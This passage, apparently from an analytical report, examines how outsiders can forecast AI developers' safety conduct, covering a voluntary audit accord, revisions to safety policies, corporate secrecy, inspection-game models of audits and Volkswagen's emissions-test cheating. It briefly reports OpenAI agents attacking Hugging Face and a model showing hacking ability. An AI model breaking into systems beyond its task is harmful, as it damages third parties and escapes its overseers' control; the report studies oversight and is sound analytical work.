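- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports

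The accord has no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and nobody is assigned to enforce it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning its recommendations into law.

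The outside auditor and the board committee are the easiest terms to check, because a company either has them or doesn't, and a listed company normally names its board committees in public. People could still argue about whether an auditor is independent. A company could confirm that it has an internal checking team, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the team does anything useful.

The internal controls are much harder to check, because almost any monitoring could count. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. A known break-in would show that a company had failed, but a year without one wouldn't show that its controls worked, because the company might have missed an incident or not disclosed it.

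Even the checkable terms have no deadline. A company that still had no board committee in 2028 could say it was working on one. Forecasters can add their own date, for example by estimating the probability that all six companies will have named an outside auditor by 29 September 2027. For voluntary commitments in general, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could report after six months on what they had done to meet each one. They also recommend matching commitments to what each company does. This would have helped with Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips to the other signatories.

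It will be hard to tell how much difference the accord makes. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier that month to give outside evaluators access, so they would probably have met the third layer without the accord. A new auditor at a company that had made no such promise would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

### Do revisions follow evidence or competition?

Developers argue that safety policies have to change because the technology does. According to Anthropic, testing every three months forced its staff to test often instead of testing well, and detailed test methods quickly went out of date. OpenAI said it revised its policy in 2025 because new techniques let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needed tests it could run more frequently. If the companies had kept their 2023 methods, they might have spent a lot of effort measuring the wrong things.

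This is a good argument for changing the tests but a weaker one for dropping a promise to pause, because a company can update its tests and still agree to stop if its safeguards aren't ready.

Critics say that companies weaken their promises when competition makes them hard to keep. Anthropic largely agrees that this happened with the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Unlike these critics, Anthropic thinks these were good reasons, partly because a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not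 enough to interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic will probably revise other promises that would make it fall behind, whether its explanation is sincere or only an excuse. A forecaster therefore doesn't have to decide who is right about the ethics.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 fits the developers' case better. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra showed the first signs of hacking ability, OpenAI tightened security and monitored more of what its models did. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, and that the security work significantly delayed research. A company that cared only about keeping up with rivals would not have accepted the expense and delays unless it feared that another break-in would hurt it more, through lost customers or new regulation.

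Advance notice would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. Anthropic can publish a revision on the day it takes effect. If a company had to announce changes 90 days ahead, it would often have to decide on them before it knew whether its next model would break the old rule, so it would have less opportunity to fit the rule to the model. Outsiders could also consider whether the old rule was about to delay a valuable release, because a change made just before such a delay is more suspicious than the same change a year earlier.

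A developer's published reasons for changing a commitment are useful if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. "We have learned a lot" could justify any revision, but an auditor with access to the test results could check Anthropic's claim that frequent testing made its tests worse. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily distinguish a reasonable update from a retreat unless companies publish a list of changes with reasons. Anthropic publishes such a list, which makes its revisions easier to criticise than most.

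If evidence drives the revisions, some of them should make the rules stricter, because some dangers will turn out to be worse than the company expected. A simple count of revisions could mislead, since a company that added five minor reporting duties and removed one major limit would look more cautious. A better test compares only the rules that could delay a model or cost a lot of money. By that standard, Anthropic's written policy has become looser overall, mainly because of the change to the pause rule. Even so, the company later went beyond its written policy by withholding Mythos Preview and delaying a training run when no rule required it to.

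### Which promises do companies keep?

Promises with dates and numbers are easier to score, and some evidence suggests that companies keep them while they are in force. Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, for example, within the six-month limit it had set in February. In the policy's first year, the tests it ran late missed their deadline by only three days. But companies can still revise precise promises. The three-month testing interval and the sixfold safety margin were among the most precise rules in Anthropic's first policy, and the company dropped both in the first revision.

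Outside checks probably help too. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies that could show they shared non-public information with the US government, and both had signed agreements with a government institute that would have noticed if they stopped. Anthropic has also followed through on its plan to seek outside reviews of its risk reports. METR published reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, roughly ten and twelve weeks after the report, although Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving it. An outside check can therefore happen as promised but too late to influence the decisions it covers.

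The evidence that naming a responsible person helps a company keep its promises is weaker. Among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and it also had the highest overall grade. But one company isn't enough to show that the officer caused the high grade. The officer also proposes policy changes together with the chief executive, so the person responsible for a promise may help rewrite it as well as keep it.

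None of these studies compares similar promises with and without a deadline, an owner or an outside check. Companies that make precise promises may also have been more careful to begin with. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so their method favours promises that outsiders can see a company keeping. This could partly explain why every company published what its models can do, but most could not show that they protected their models' weights.

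How hard a promise is to keep seems to matter more than any of these features. Companies usually keep promises that are easy to keep or that fit their existing plans, but, as with other signals, this is weak evidence of how they would behave under pressure. Keeping the unconditional promise to pause could have made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier, and the company dropped that promise before it was tested. A forecaster should assign a high probability to a company keeping a promise to publish a report next quarter. For a promise that would be hard to keep and may not come due for two years, most of the uncertainty is about whether it will still be in force.

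## How does a company's secrecy differ from a state's?

Outsiders can read every version of a developer's safety framework, but they rarely see the internal arguments that lead to changes. Political scientists have spent decades studying how states cope with rivals that hide their plans, and some of their findings apply to AI developers. But different laws govern company secrecy, and more outsiders have a right to inspect a company than a state.

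### Law, people and money

A state can imprison people who reveal its secrets. In the United States, the president sets the rules for classifying information, and leaking defence information is a crime. A company relies mostly on civil law. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not stop a competitor from working out the same information independently. Companies also use confidentiality contracts, which bind only the people who sign them, and legal privilege, which covers a lawyer's advice but not the underlying facts.

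Outsiders can force a company to reveal information. A court can order it to hand over documents in a lawsuit, police with a warrant can search its offices, and European regulators can demand information about its models. A state is sovereign, so foreign inspectors normally need its consent to enter a military base. Its own courts and legislature can demand more, but the government can often refuse by citing national security. But anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to private companies.

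Staff also leave companies more freely. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California, which does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs can't lawfully take documents but will remember what worked. An intelligence officer who took similar knowledge to a rival state would commit a serious crime. This turnover probably helps competitors more than auditors, because former employees still have to keep the company's secrets from the public. However, US law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

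Owners and lenders expect a company to tell them about its finances. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus ran to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus also disclosed contracts for computing power, under which Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029. Anthropic expected to have all the SpaceX capacity by December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month. A forecaster could infer that Anthropic would soon be able to train much larger models. People who buy a state's bonds learn about its taxes and debts, but they have no right to know when its weapons will be delivered.

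### Deep and shallow secrets

Some secrets are harder to investigate because outsiders don't know they exist. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) builds on work by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele to distinguish "shallow" from "deep" government secrets. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can partly guess what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that nobody else can investigate or influence what they do. In one of Pozen's examples, an employee who knows that her boss held a private meeting about her performance can ask what happened, but she won't think to ask if she doesn't know about the meeting.

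The same problem affects freedom of information requests. Unredacted (2010), a blog about government secrecy, notes that it is hard to request information you don't know exists.

An AI company's undisclosed training method is usually a shallow secret. Outsiders know that developers have such methods, so an auditor can ask about them and a competitor can try to work them out. An unannounced model is a deep secret if outsiders have no reason to suspect it exists. The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters was also a deep secret, because few outsiders would have thought to ask whether the filters covered contractors' conversations.

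Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so a model that most of them use is known to thousands of people. But they all work for the same company and have similar reasons to stay quiet. In Pozen's example of a CIA plot to kill a foreign leader, telling a few Justice Department lawyers could make a big difference, because their job is to enforce the law and they might object. An evaluator inside an AI company could have a similar effect, even if it published nothing.

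Timing matters because outsiders can influence a decision only before someone carries it out. Pozen would still consider the assassination plot a deep secret if the public learned of it immediately afterwards. By this standard, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 late for outsiders to influence whether staff should use it, but in time for them to ask about its successor.

Whether a secret counts as deep also depends on how broadly someone describes it. During the Second World War, Americans expected their government to develop new weapons, but hardly anyone expected an atomic bomb. Similarly, outsiders can safely assume that every frontier developer has an unreleased model. Before April 2026, they had much less reason to assume that Anthropic had one capable of breaking into major operating systems on its own. Forecasters should therefore ask broad questions, such as "What is the most capable system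 your staff use?", as well as questions about models they have heard of.

Companies can make a deep secret shallow by disclosing that it exists without revealing its contents. For example, a developer could publish the number of unreleased models its staff use without describing any of them. Similarly, when Anthropic discloses that it has redacted a risk report, readers can't see the missing text but know to ask about it.

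### What an inspection gives away

Asking questions is often not enough, so an outsider may want to inspect. States rarely let their rivals inspect them, even when both would benefit from an agreement to limit weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one that might secretly build weapons and one that monitors it. An agreement has to reveal enough for the monitor to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather use the information to attack or to win an arms race.

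Suppose running a secret weapons programme leaves a state 1 unit worse off and has a 10% chance of succeeding before the next round of monitoring. Success would leave the state 50 units better off than if it were caught and punished, so the expected gain from cheating is 10% of 50, minus 1, or 4 units. The state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10 units, if monitors catch the programme or if it succeeds and the new weapons become known. The chance of losing those benefits must be at least 40% to deter cheating, so monitors have to catch at least a third of the 90% of programmes that have not yet succeeded.

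If the programme has a 15% chance of success instead, the monitors have to catch 59%. If any inspections that could catch more than half would also show the monitor how to win a war, an agreement can work in the first case but not in this one, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials couldn't be sure without inspecting Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it still had something to hide. Outsiders could make the same mistake about an AI developer that refuses an audit, because it might be protecting a trade secret rather than hiding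 a broken promise.

Better inspection methods can solve part of the problem. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually agreed on more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

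For AI developers, the trade-off is probably milder for model weights than for training methods. An evaluator can test a model by sending it questions while the weights stay on the company's computers. A thief might exploit the evaluator's connection, but the company can reduce that risk with better security. Training methods are harder to protect because reading one is enough to copy it. An inspector who examines the code for a training run may learn what makes the company's models better than its rivals', and can't forget it. Some checks need much less information. To confirm that a run stayed below an agreed size, an inspector might only need to know how much computing power it used, much as the missile sensor reported only what the treaty required.

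An auditor is less threatening to a developer than a rival army is to a state, because the auditor doesn't train frontier models. The developer mainly worries that the auditor will leak something or that one of the auditor's staff will take a job with a competitor. A regulator can be more threatening than an auditor, since it may restrict a model after learning what the model can do. That is often the point of regulation, but it gives a developer a reason to reveal as little as possible.

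A neutral intermediary can help by seeing everything and reporting only whether the company complied. Both sides have to trust that it is honest and able to keep secrets. Coe and Vaynman write that a state may suspect the intermediary will ignore the other side's cheating or be infiltrated by spies. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq. Similarly, an auditor that works for several competing developers would be an attractive target for thieves. A report that covers only compliance would also leave out much of what a forecaster needs, such as the company's plans.

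### A missile field and a data centre

Large installations are hard to hide, whether a state or a company owns them. The table compares what an outsider could learn about a field of missile silos and a data centre that uses one gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

| Question | Missile field | One-gigawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Where is it, and how big is it?** | Satellites can find and count the silos | Satellites can find the buildings, and planning and power records often give the size |
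| **What does it contain?** | Up to one missile per silo, though some may be empty | Roughly 500,000 AI chips, if each needs two kilowatts including cooling |
| **What is it for?** | Launching missiles | Training, research or serving customers |
| **How fast can it change?** | New silos take years, but new targets can take minutes | New buildings take years, but chips can switch tasks within hours |
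| **Who has a right to inspect it?** | Usually only the owner's government, unless a treaty allows others | Courts, safety inspectors and some regulators, and often lenders |

Outsiders can estimate a state's or a company's capacity well ahead of time but have much more trouble with its intentions. A missile silo has only one purpose, while a data centre can either serve customers or train new models. If a developer moved 50,000 chips from serving customers to training a new model, the data centre would look the same from above and might use about the same amount of power, yet this could be the decision an auditor wanted to anticipate.

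Between the world wars, states agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They couldn't agree to limit air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making military aircraft. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and that states don't want to give up the valuable civilian ones. Similarly, a limit on training runs would be easier to check if training needed its own kind of building, but developers would lose a lot of flexibility if they had to keep their training chips separate.

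A trained model is even harder to track than the chips. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but often missed smaller ones on mobile launchers. A company can copy a model's weights to another data centre without moving anything a satellite could see.

### Do companies pay for backing down?

Outsiders can also learn from what leaders say in public, if the leaders would be penalized for breaking their word. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, calls the penalty for backing down "audience costs". In his model, two states in a crisis repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more a leader loses by backing down. A leader who doesn't want to fight would rather back down early than face a larger penalty later, so continuing to escalate is evidence that a leader is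 willing to fight. Fearon concludes that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly because voters can punish their leaders. This is a version of the "tying hands" signal that Quek describes.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for domestic political penalties for leaders who backed down from threats in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually made vague threats that left them a way out. Voters cared more about whether the policy was good than whether the leader was consistent. Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid bluffing when the penalty would be high, so the penalties are real but rarely visible. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test.

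A developer's promise not to release a dangerous model is more like a promise to stay out of a war than a threat to start one. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues) argues that if the public punishes inconsistency, we should expect it to punish leaders who break a promise to stay out as well as those who back down from a threat. For a company, the punishment might come from customers, investors and staff.

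Customers punished OpenAI in early 2026 after it agreed to supply AI to the US Department of Defense. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the same day, so anger about the war may have contributed. Two days later, Sam Altman admitted the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would revise it. The boycott was small compared with OpenAI's business. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that organisers claimed 2.5 million supporters, including people who had only shared news of the boycott, while ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users. Customers objected mainly to the deal itself rather than to a broken promise, as Snyder and Borghard would expect.

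Research on other industries gives mixed evidence on how much customers can influence companies. BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026), a University of Chicago research brief, describes a study of 116 controversial corporate stances. Customers who agreed with a stance spent about 19% more in the following month, and those who strongly disagreed spent about 12% less. Some of the effect remained a year later. But a well-publicised stance raised revenue by about 3% on average, so a company can annoy many of its customers and still gain. Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports research on more than 500 companies, which found that consumer campaigns rarely succeed because shopping habits are hard to change. It suggests that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have more power.

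Anthropic's shareholders have limited power over its leaders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that one share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote, and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can sell their shares or sue over false statements, but they can't outvote the founders.

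Shareholders may not want to enforce promises about safety. When Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He didn't say how much confidence is enough, so it would be hard to show that he had broken his word. Shareholders are also more likely to punish the company for missing a sales target than for releasing a model too early, and many would be pleased if that model sold well.

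Staff are better placed than outsiders to notice a broken promise because they see what the company does. They are also expensive to lose. Anthropic, for example, earned over $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026. Some staff object publicly, as when an OpenAI research scientist wrote of the company's defence deal, "I personally don't think this deal was worth it". Employees have sometimes forced a company to reverse a decision, as when OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023. But those employees wanted to keep their chief executive, and there is less evidence that staff can make a company keep a costly safety promise.

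Before OpenAI signed its deal, Anthropic had refused to let the Department of Defense use its models without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also gained users, but it had risked a major customer to keep these limits, so its refusal is better evidence of its intentions than the promise it made to shareholders.

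### Which is harder to anticipate?

Companies may be easier to anticipate than states, partly because they have more trouble keeping secrets. A regulator can demand a company's documents, a court can make its executives testify, and its staff can leave for a competitor. Companies also have simpler aims. A developer needs money, chips and customers, and outsiders can observe all three to some extent. A government has to balance security, elections, alliances and the economy, and its priorities may change completely after an election.

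On the other hand, states have existed for longer. Historians can study how a government behaved in dozens of crises, whereas Anthropic has existed only since 2021 and has often rewritten its safety policy. Many states publish military doctrines and budgets, and their largest weapons take years to build. A doctrine can be misleading, but armed forces train and buy equipment to carry it out, so a state would struggle to abandon it quickly.

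States can still act suddenly when they don't need to build anything. *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026) describes a surprise de facto ban that the US government imposed on two of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. A cloud computing analyst told Fortune that investors should have expected the government to intervene at some point. That may be right, but even an investor who expected intervention would have had trouble predicting which models it would affect or when.

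On balance, a company's secrets are easier to obtain than a state's, but its decisions may still be harder to anticipate. Legal demands take weeks or months, while a developer can reassign its chips or staff in a day. Outsiders' legal rights will mostly help them learn about such quick decisions after they are made.

### Developers with close ties to a state

Some developers combine both kinds of secrecy. OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense puts its models on the department's classified network. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reports that the contract lets the department use them for "all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight rules. OpenAI says the agreement rules out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

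This work is a shallow secret, because everyone knows about the contract, but a particular use of the models could be a deep one. Auditors without security clearance couldn't check whether the department was respecting OpenAI's limits, and an employee who revealed a classified breach to the public could go to prison. Even OpenAI might not know about every use. To forecast what happens under the contract, outsiders have to predict both how officials will interpret "lawful" and what OpenAI will tolerate.

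The government's influence can also extend beyond classified work. A developer that depends on defence contracts might delay a model's release or relax a restriction to please officials. An auditor who saw only the company's commercial plans could misjudge why it did so.

Chinese developers raise a similar problem because the state can both direct a company and stop it from sharing information. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Its 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A foreign regulator could therefore ask a Chinese developer and an American developer the same questions and get far fewer answers from the Chinese one, even if it wanted to cooperate.

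Many Chinese developers have private owners, compete fiercely with each other and want customers abroad, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as branches of the government. Some, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have published the weights of their models, so outsiders can study those models more closely than most American ones. But outsiders can learn little from the weights about what a company will build next or what officials have asked it to do.

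A company's ties to the state can make some of its choices easier to predict. If the Chinese government publicly makes a technology a priority, companies that need its approval or funding will probably invest in it. Predicting whether officials will block a particular release is much harder, because they may decide in private and the company may not be free to explain.

Foreign investors have occasionally given outsiders some leverage. For years, China kept American regulators from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. It allowed the inspections in 2022, after the United States passed a law that could have forced those companies off American exchanges. A Chinese AI developer that wants to raise money abroad may have to accept similar checks, but one that can rely on state funding and domestic customers has less reason to do so.

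## How does a developer behave when it knows it is being audited?

A developer that accepts outside checks can still change its behavior in response to them. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which a company chooses whether to break a rule and an auditor chooses whether to look. Researchers developed the game in the 1960s to help monitor arms control treaties, and others have since applied it to tax evasion, pollution and fare dodging.

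### When do audits deter a violation?

Suppose a company would gain *g* by breaking a rule, perhaps by skipping a safety test to release a model sooner. The auditor audits the company with probability *a*. An audit detects the violation with probability *d*, and if it does, the company pays a fine *F*. On average, breaking the rule is worth *g* − *adF*, while complying is worth zero. The company therefore does at least as well by complying if the audit probability *a* is at least *g*/(*dF*).

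Say that skipping the test would gain the company $50 million. A fine of $1 million can't deter it, because even a company that expected certain detection would come out $49 million ahead. A fine of $900 million would deter it if audits took place about 5.6% of the time and never missed anything. If each audit had only a one in four chance of detecting the violation, the auditor would have to audit 22% of the time. (Legal limits on fines vary about this widely, since some are fixed sums and others rise with a company's revenue.)

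This calculation assumes the company keeps its $50 million after an audit catches it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a version in which a violator who is caught also loses the gain, so the company risks *g* + *F*. With the large fine, the required audit rate changes little, to 5.3%. But the $1 million fine could now deter the company, provided that the auditor checked at least 98% of the time and missed nothing. A regulator that can only impose small fines would therefore benefit a lot from the power to confiscate what a company earned by breaking the rule.

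The game covers only deliberate violations. A company that leaves a safety filter off by mistake isn't weighing a gain against a fine, although a large fine might lead it to check its filters more often.

### What does reputation add?

A company may also lose customers and investors when an audit catches it. If this reputational loss is *L*, the auditor needs to audit with probability *g*/(*d*(*F* + *L*)). Suppose the fine is only $1 million, too small to deter a violation by itself, but the company would also lose $499 million in future business. Auditing 10% of the time would then be enough if audits never missed a violation, or 40% of the time if they detected one in four.

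*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data protection law. In its illustrative example, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees and the reputational loss is 1 billion. The company should comply if the chance of a breach that leads to a penalty is above 2.9%. Because the fine is already large compared with the cost of complying, deterrence is limited by the regulator's ability to detect breaches.

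Reputational losses can be much larger than fines. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) studied British financial penalties between 2001 and January 2011. Regulators then normally announced a case only after finishing it and setting the penalty, so the researchers could measure how share prices reacted to a single piece of news. They removed cases that had leaked or coincided with other news, which left 40. On average, the companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times their fines.

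But shareholders punished companies only for harming customers or investors. When the misconduct harmed third parties, as money laundering does, share prices did not react. The losses were also smaller for larger companies and unrelated to the size of the fine, so a forecaster shouldn't estimate a developer's reputational loss by multiplying its fine by nine.

The worst harms from frontier AI would fall mostly on third parties. For example, the victims of a biological attack might never have used the model that helped the attacker. Reputation is therefore more likely to stop a developer from misleading its customers or shareholders than from endangering strangers. A catastrophe traced to one company's model would probably hurt its sales, but a company that skipped a test without causing visible harm might lose very little. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues argue that regulators should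 impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, because the market won't impose them.

### Why can an auditor predict a rate but not a violation?

Audits cost money, so if a company always complied, its auditor could save money by not auditing. The company would then gain by breaking the rule, so the auditor would start auditing again, and the company would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, the company chooses at random whether to comply, and the auditor chooses at random whether to audit.

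*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out how often a company breaks a rule and how often an auditor checks. The company breaks the rule just often enough that the auditor gains nothing on average by auditing. For example, if an audit costs $2 million, never misses a violation, and is worth $20 million to the auditor when it finds one, the auditor breaks even when the company violates the rule 10% of the time. The auditor in turn audits 5.6% of the time, so the company does equally well on average whether it complies or cheats.

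An auditor who knew all these numbers could forecast a 10% chance of a violation in any given month, but could not predict which months would have one. If the company always cheated just before a product launch, the auditor would audit before launches and the company would have to stop. Real companies will be somewhat more predictable, because people are bad at acting randomly and a violation is worth more in some months than in others.

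In this equilibrium, a larger fine doesn't reduce violations. If the fine doubled to $1.8 billion, the auditor would audit half as often and the company would still violate 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on what audits cost and what the auditor gains from catching a violation. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the violation rate. Anyone predicting a developer's conduct should therefore look at the auditor's budget as well as the developer's incentives.

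Ishikawa and Fontanari found that large fines deter cheating in simulated populations whose members copy their more successful peers. Fines barely above the gain from cheating also deterred it, while medium-sized fines were the least effective. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the fine made no difference. The simulations involve many interchangeable people, so the results may not apply to a handful of AI developers.

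An auditor can do better by committing in advance to an audit rate. If a law or contract obliges it to audit slightly more than 5.6% of the time, even when it expects to find nothing, the company's best choice is to comply every time. The commitment works only while the auditor has audits left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows this for inspectors with a limited number of visits.

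Suppose an auditor can visit only once in two quarters, and the company would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation. The auditor should visit in the first quarter with a probability just over one third, and otherwise save its visit for the second. The company will then comply in the first quarter, because it does slightly better by waiting to see whether the auditor uses up the visit, which would let it cheat safely in the second. An evaluator whose contract allows two visits a year has the same problem if it has used both by December, unless it also has the right to come back unannounced.

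### Volkswagen's emissions software

A company can also reduce the chance that an audit finds anything. Volkswagen did this for years with its diesel cars, and its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department describes how.

In 2006, Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, which was about to enforce much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides. Supervisors realised they couldn't design an engine that would meet the limits and still attract enough customers. They also knew regulators would test the cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published sequences of speeds. Engineers therefore wrote software that detected these sequences and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit.

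Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating in late 2006. A supervisor went ahead anyway and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 parts of some cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on their exhaust systems. They made the cheating more precise by having cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told customers that it was an improvement.

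In the inspection game's terms, Volkswagen had pushed *d*, the chance that an audit detects a violation, close to zero for the official test. If a company gains $50 million from a violation and the fine is $900 million, even constant audits can't deter it when each has less than a 5.6% chance of detecting the violation. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have achieved very little.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving three cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. When Volkswagen employees learned of the results in 2014, supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate with regulators. They kept offering false explanations and supposed fixes well into 2015. By then, confessing would have brought a large penalty almost immediately, while hiding the software gave them a chance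 of avoiding one. Large fines can discourage companies from admitting that they cheated, as well as from cheating.

Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties for about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That was in addition to a partial settlement that the Congressional Research Service puts at $14.7 billion. Together, these come to roughly $32,000 per car. The supervisors in 2006 may not have imagined penalties this large, but they clearly thought about the risk of detection.

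An outsider in 2006 could have known that the new emissions limits were strict, that Volkswagen badly wanted to sell diesel cars in America, and that the test was public. These facts would have justified some road tests, though not an accusation. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for software that detects emissions tests, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. An AI auditor can take a similar precaution by testing the version of a model that customers use, with questions the developer hasn't seen.

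### How companies control information about risk

Volkswagen hid a fact it already knew. Companies can also influence what anyone finds out in the first place. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four types of practice that make risks harder to see. Well-known cases from those industries illustrate each type:

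- Companies can influence which research takes place. In 1954, American cigarette companies set up their own research committee, which paid for a lot of work on causes of disease other than smoking.
- They can control who sees the results. The chemical companies DuPont and 3M suppressed internal studies on the toxicity of PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, for more than 20 years. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled and agreed to publish summaries of its trials.
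- They can affect how much people trust the evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a meeting of cigarette executives in December 1953, where they decided not to attack the scientific findings directly but to ask for more evidence.
- They can avoid acknowledging a risk. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

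Burying a study calls for a different kind of audit than deciding not to do one. An auditor with access to a company's files could find a buried study, but not the results of a study the company decided never to do. An AI developer could similarly run only easy tests to avoid learning that its model helps people build weapons.

Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven groups of policies, including compulsory experiments, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and limits on confidentiality. They also consider giving companies more legal privilege. A developer that expects its private risk assessments to end up in court has a reason not to write them, so privilege could lead to more candid assessments. But it could also stop outsiders from reading them.

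Unlike the cigarette companies, AI executives often talk about the dangers of their products. AlgorithmWatch regards this as a corporate strategy too. Whatever the motive, a developer can be candid about the long-term risks of AI and still hide a specific failure.

### Gaming repeated audits

Some laws require companies to report the same metrics year after year, which gives them many chances to adjust what they report. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this problem. A company reports a number in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports under the European Union's rules for online platforms. For an AI developer, the number could be the share of dangerous requests that its model refuses.

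The auditor first chooses an audit rule. The company then chooses how to report, knowing the rule and, in most cases, the audit dates. It can report old figures, add a fixed 5 percentage points to its figure, or calculate the figure in five ways and report the best result. It can also base an exaggerated figure on a smaller sample, or exaggerate only in rounds without an audit. Neither side can change its plan later.

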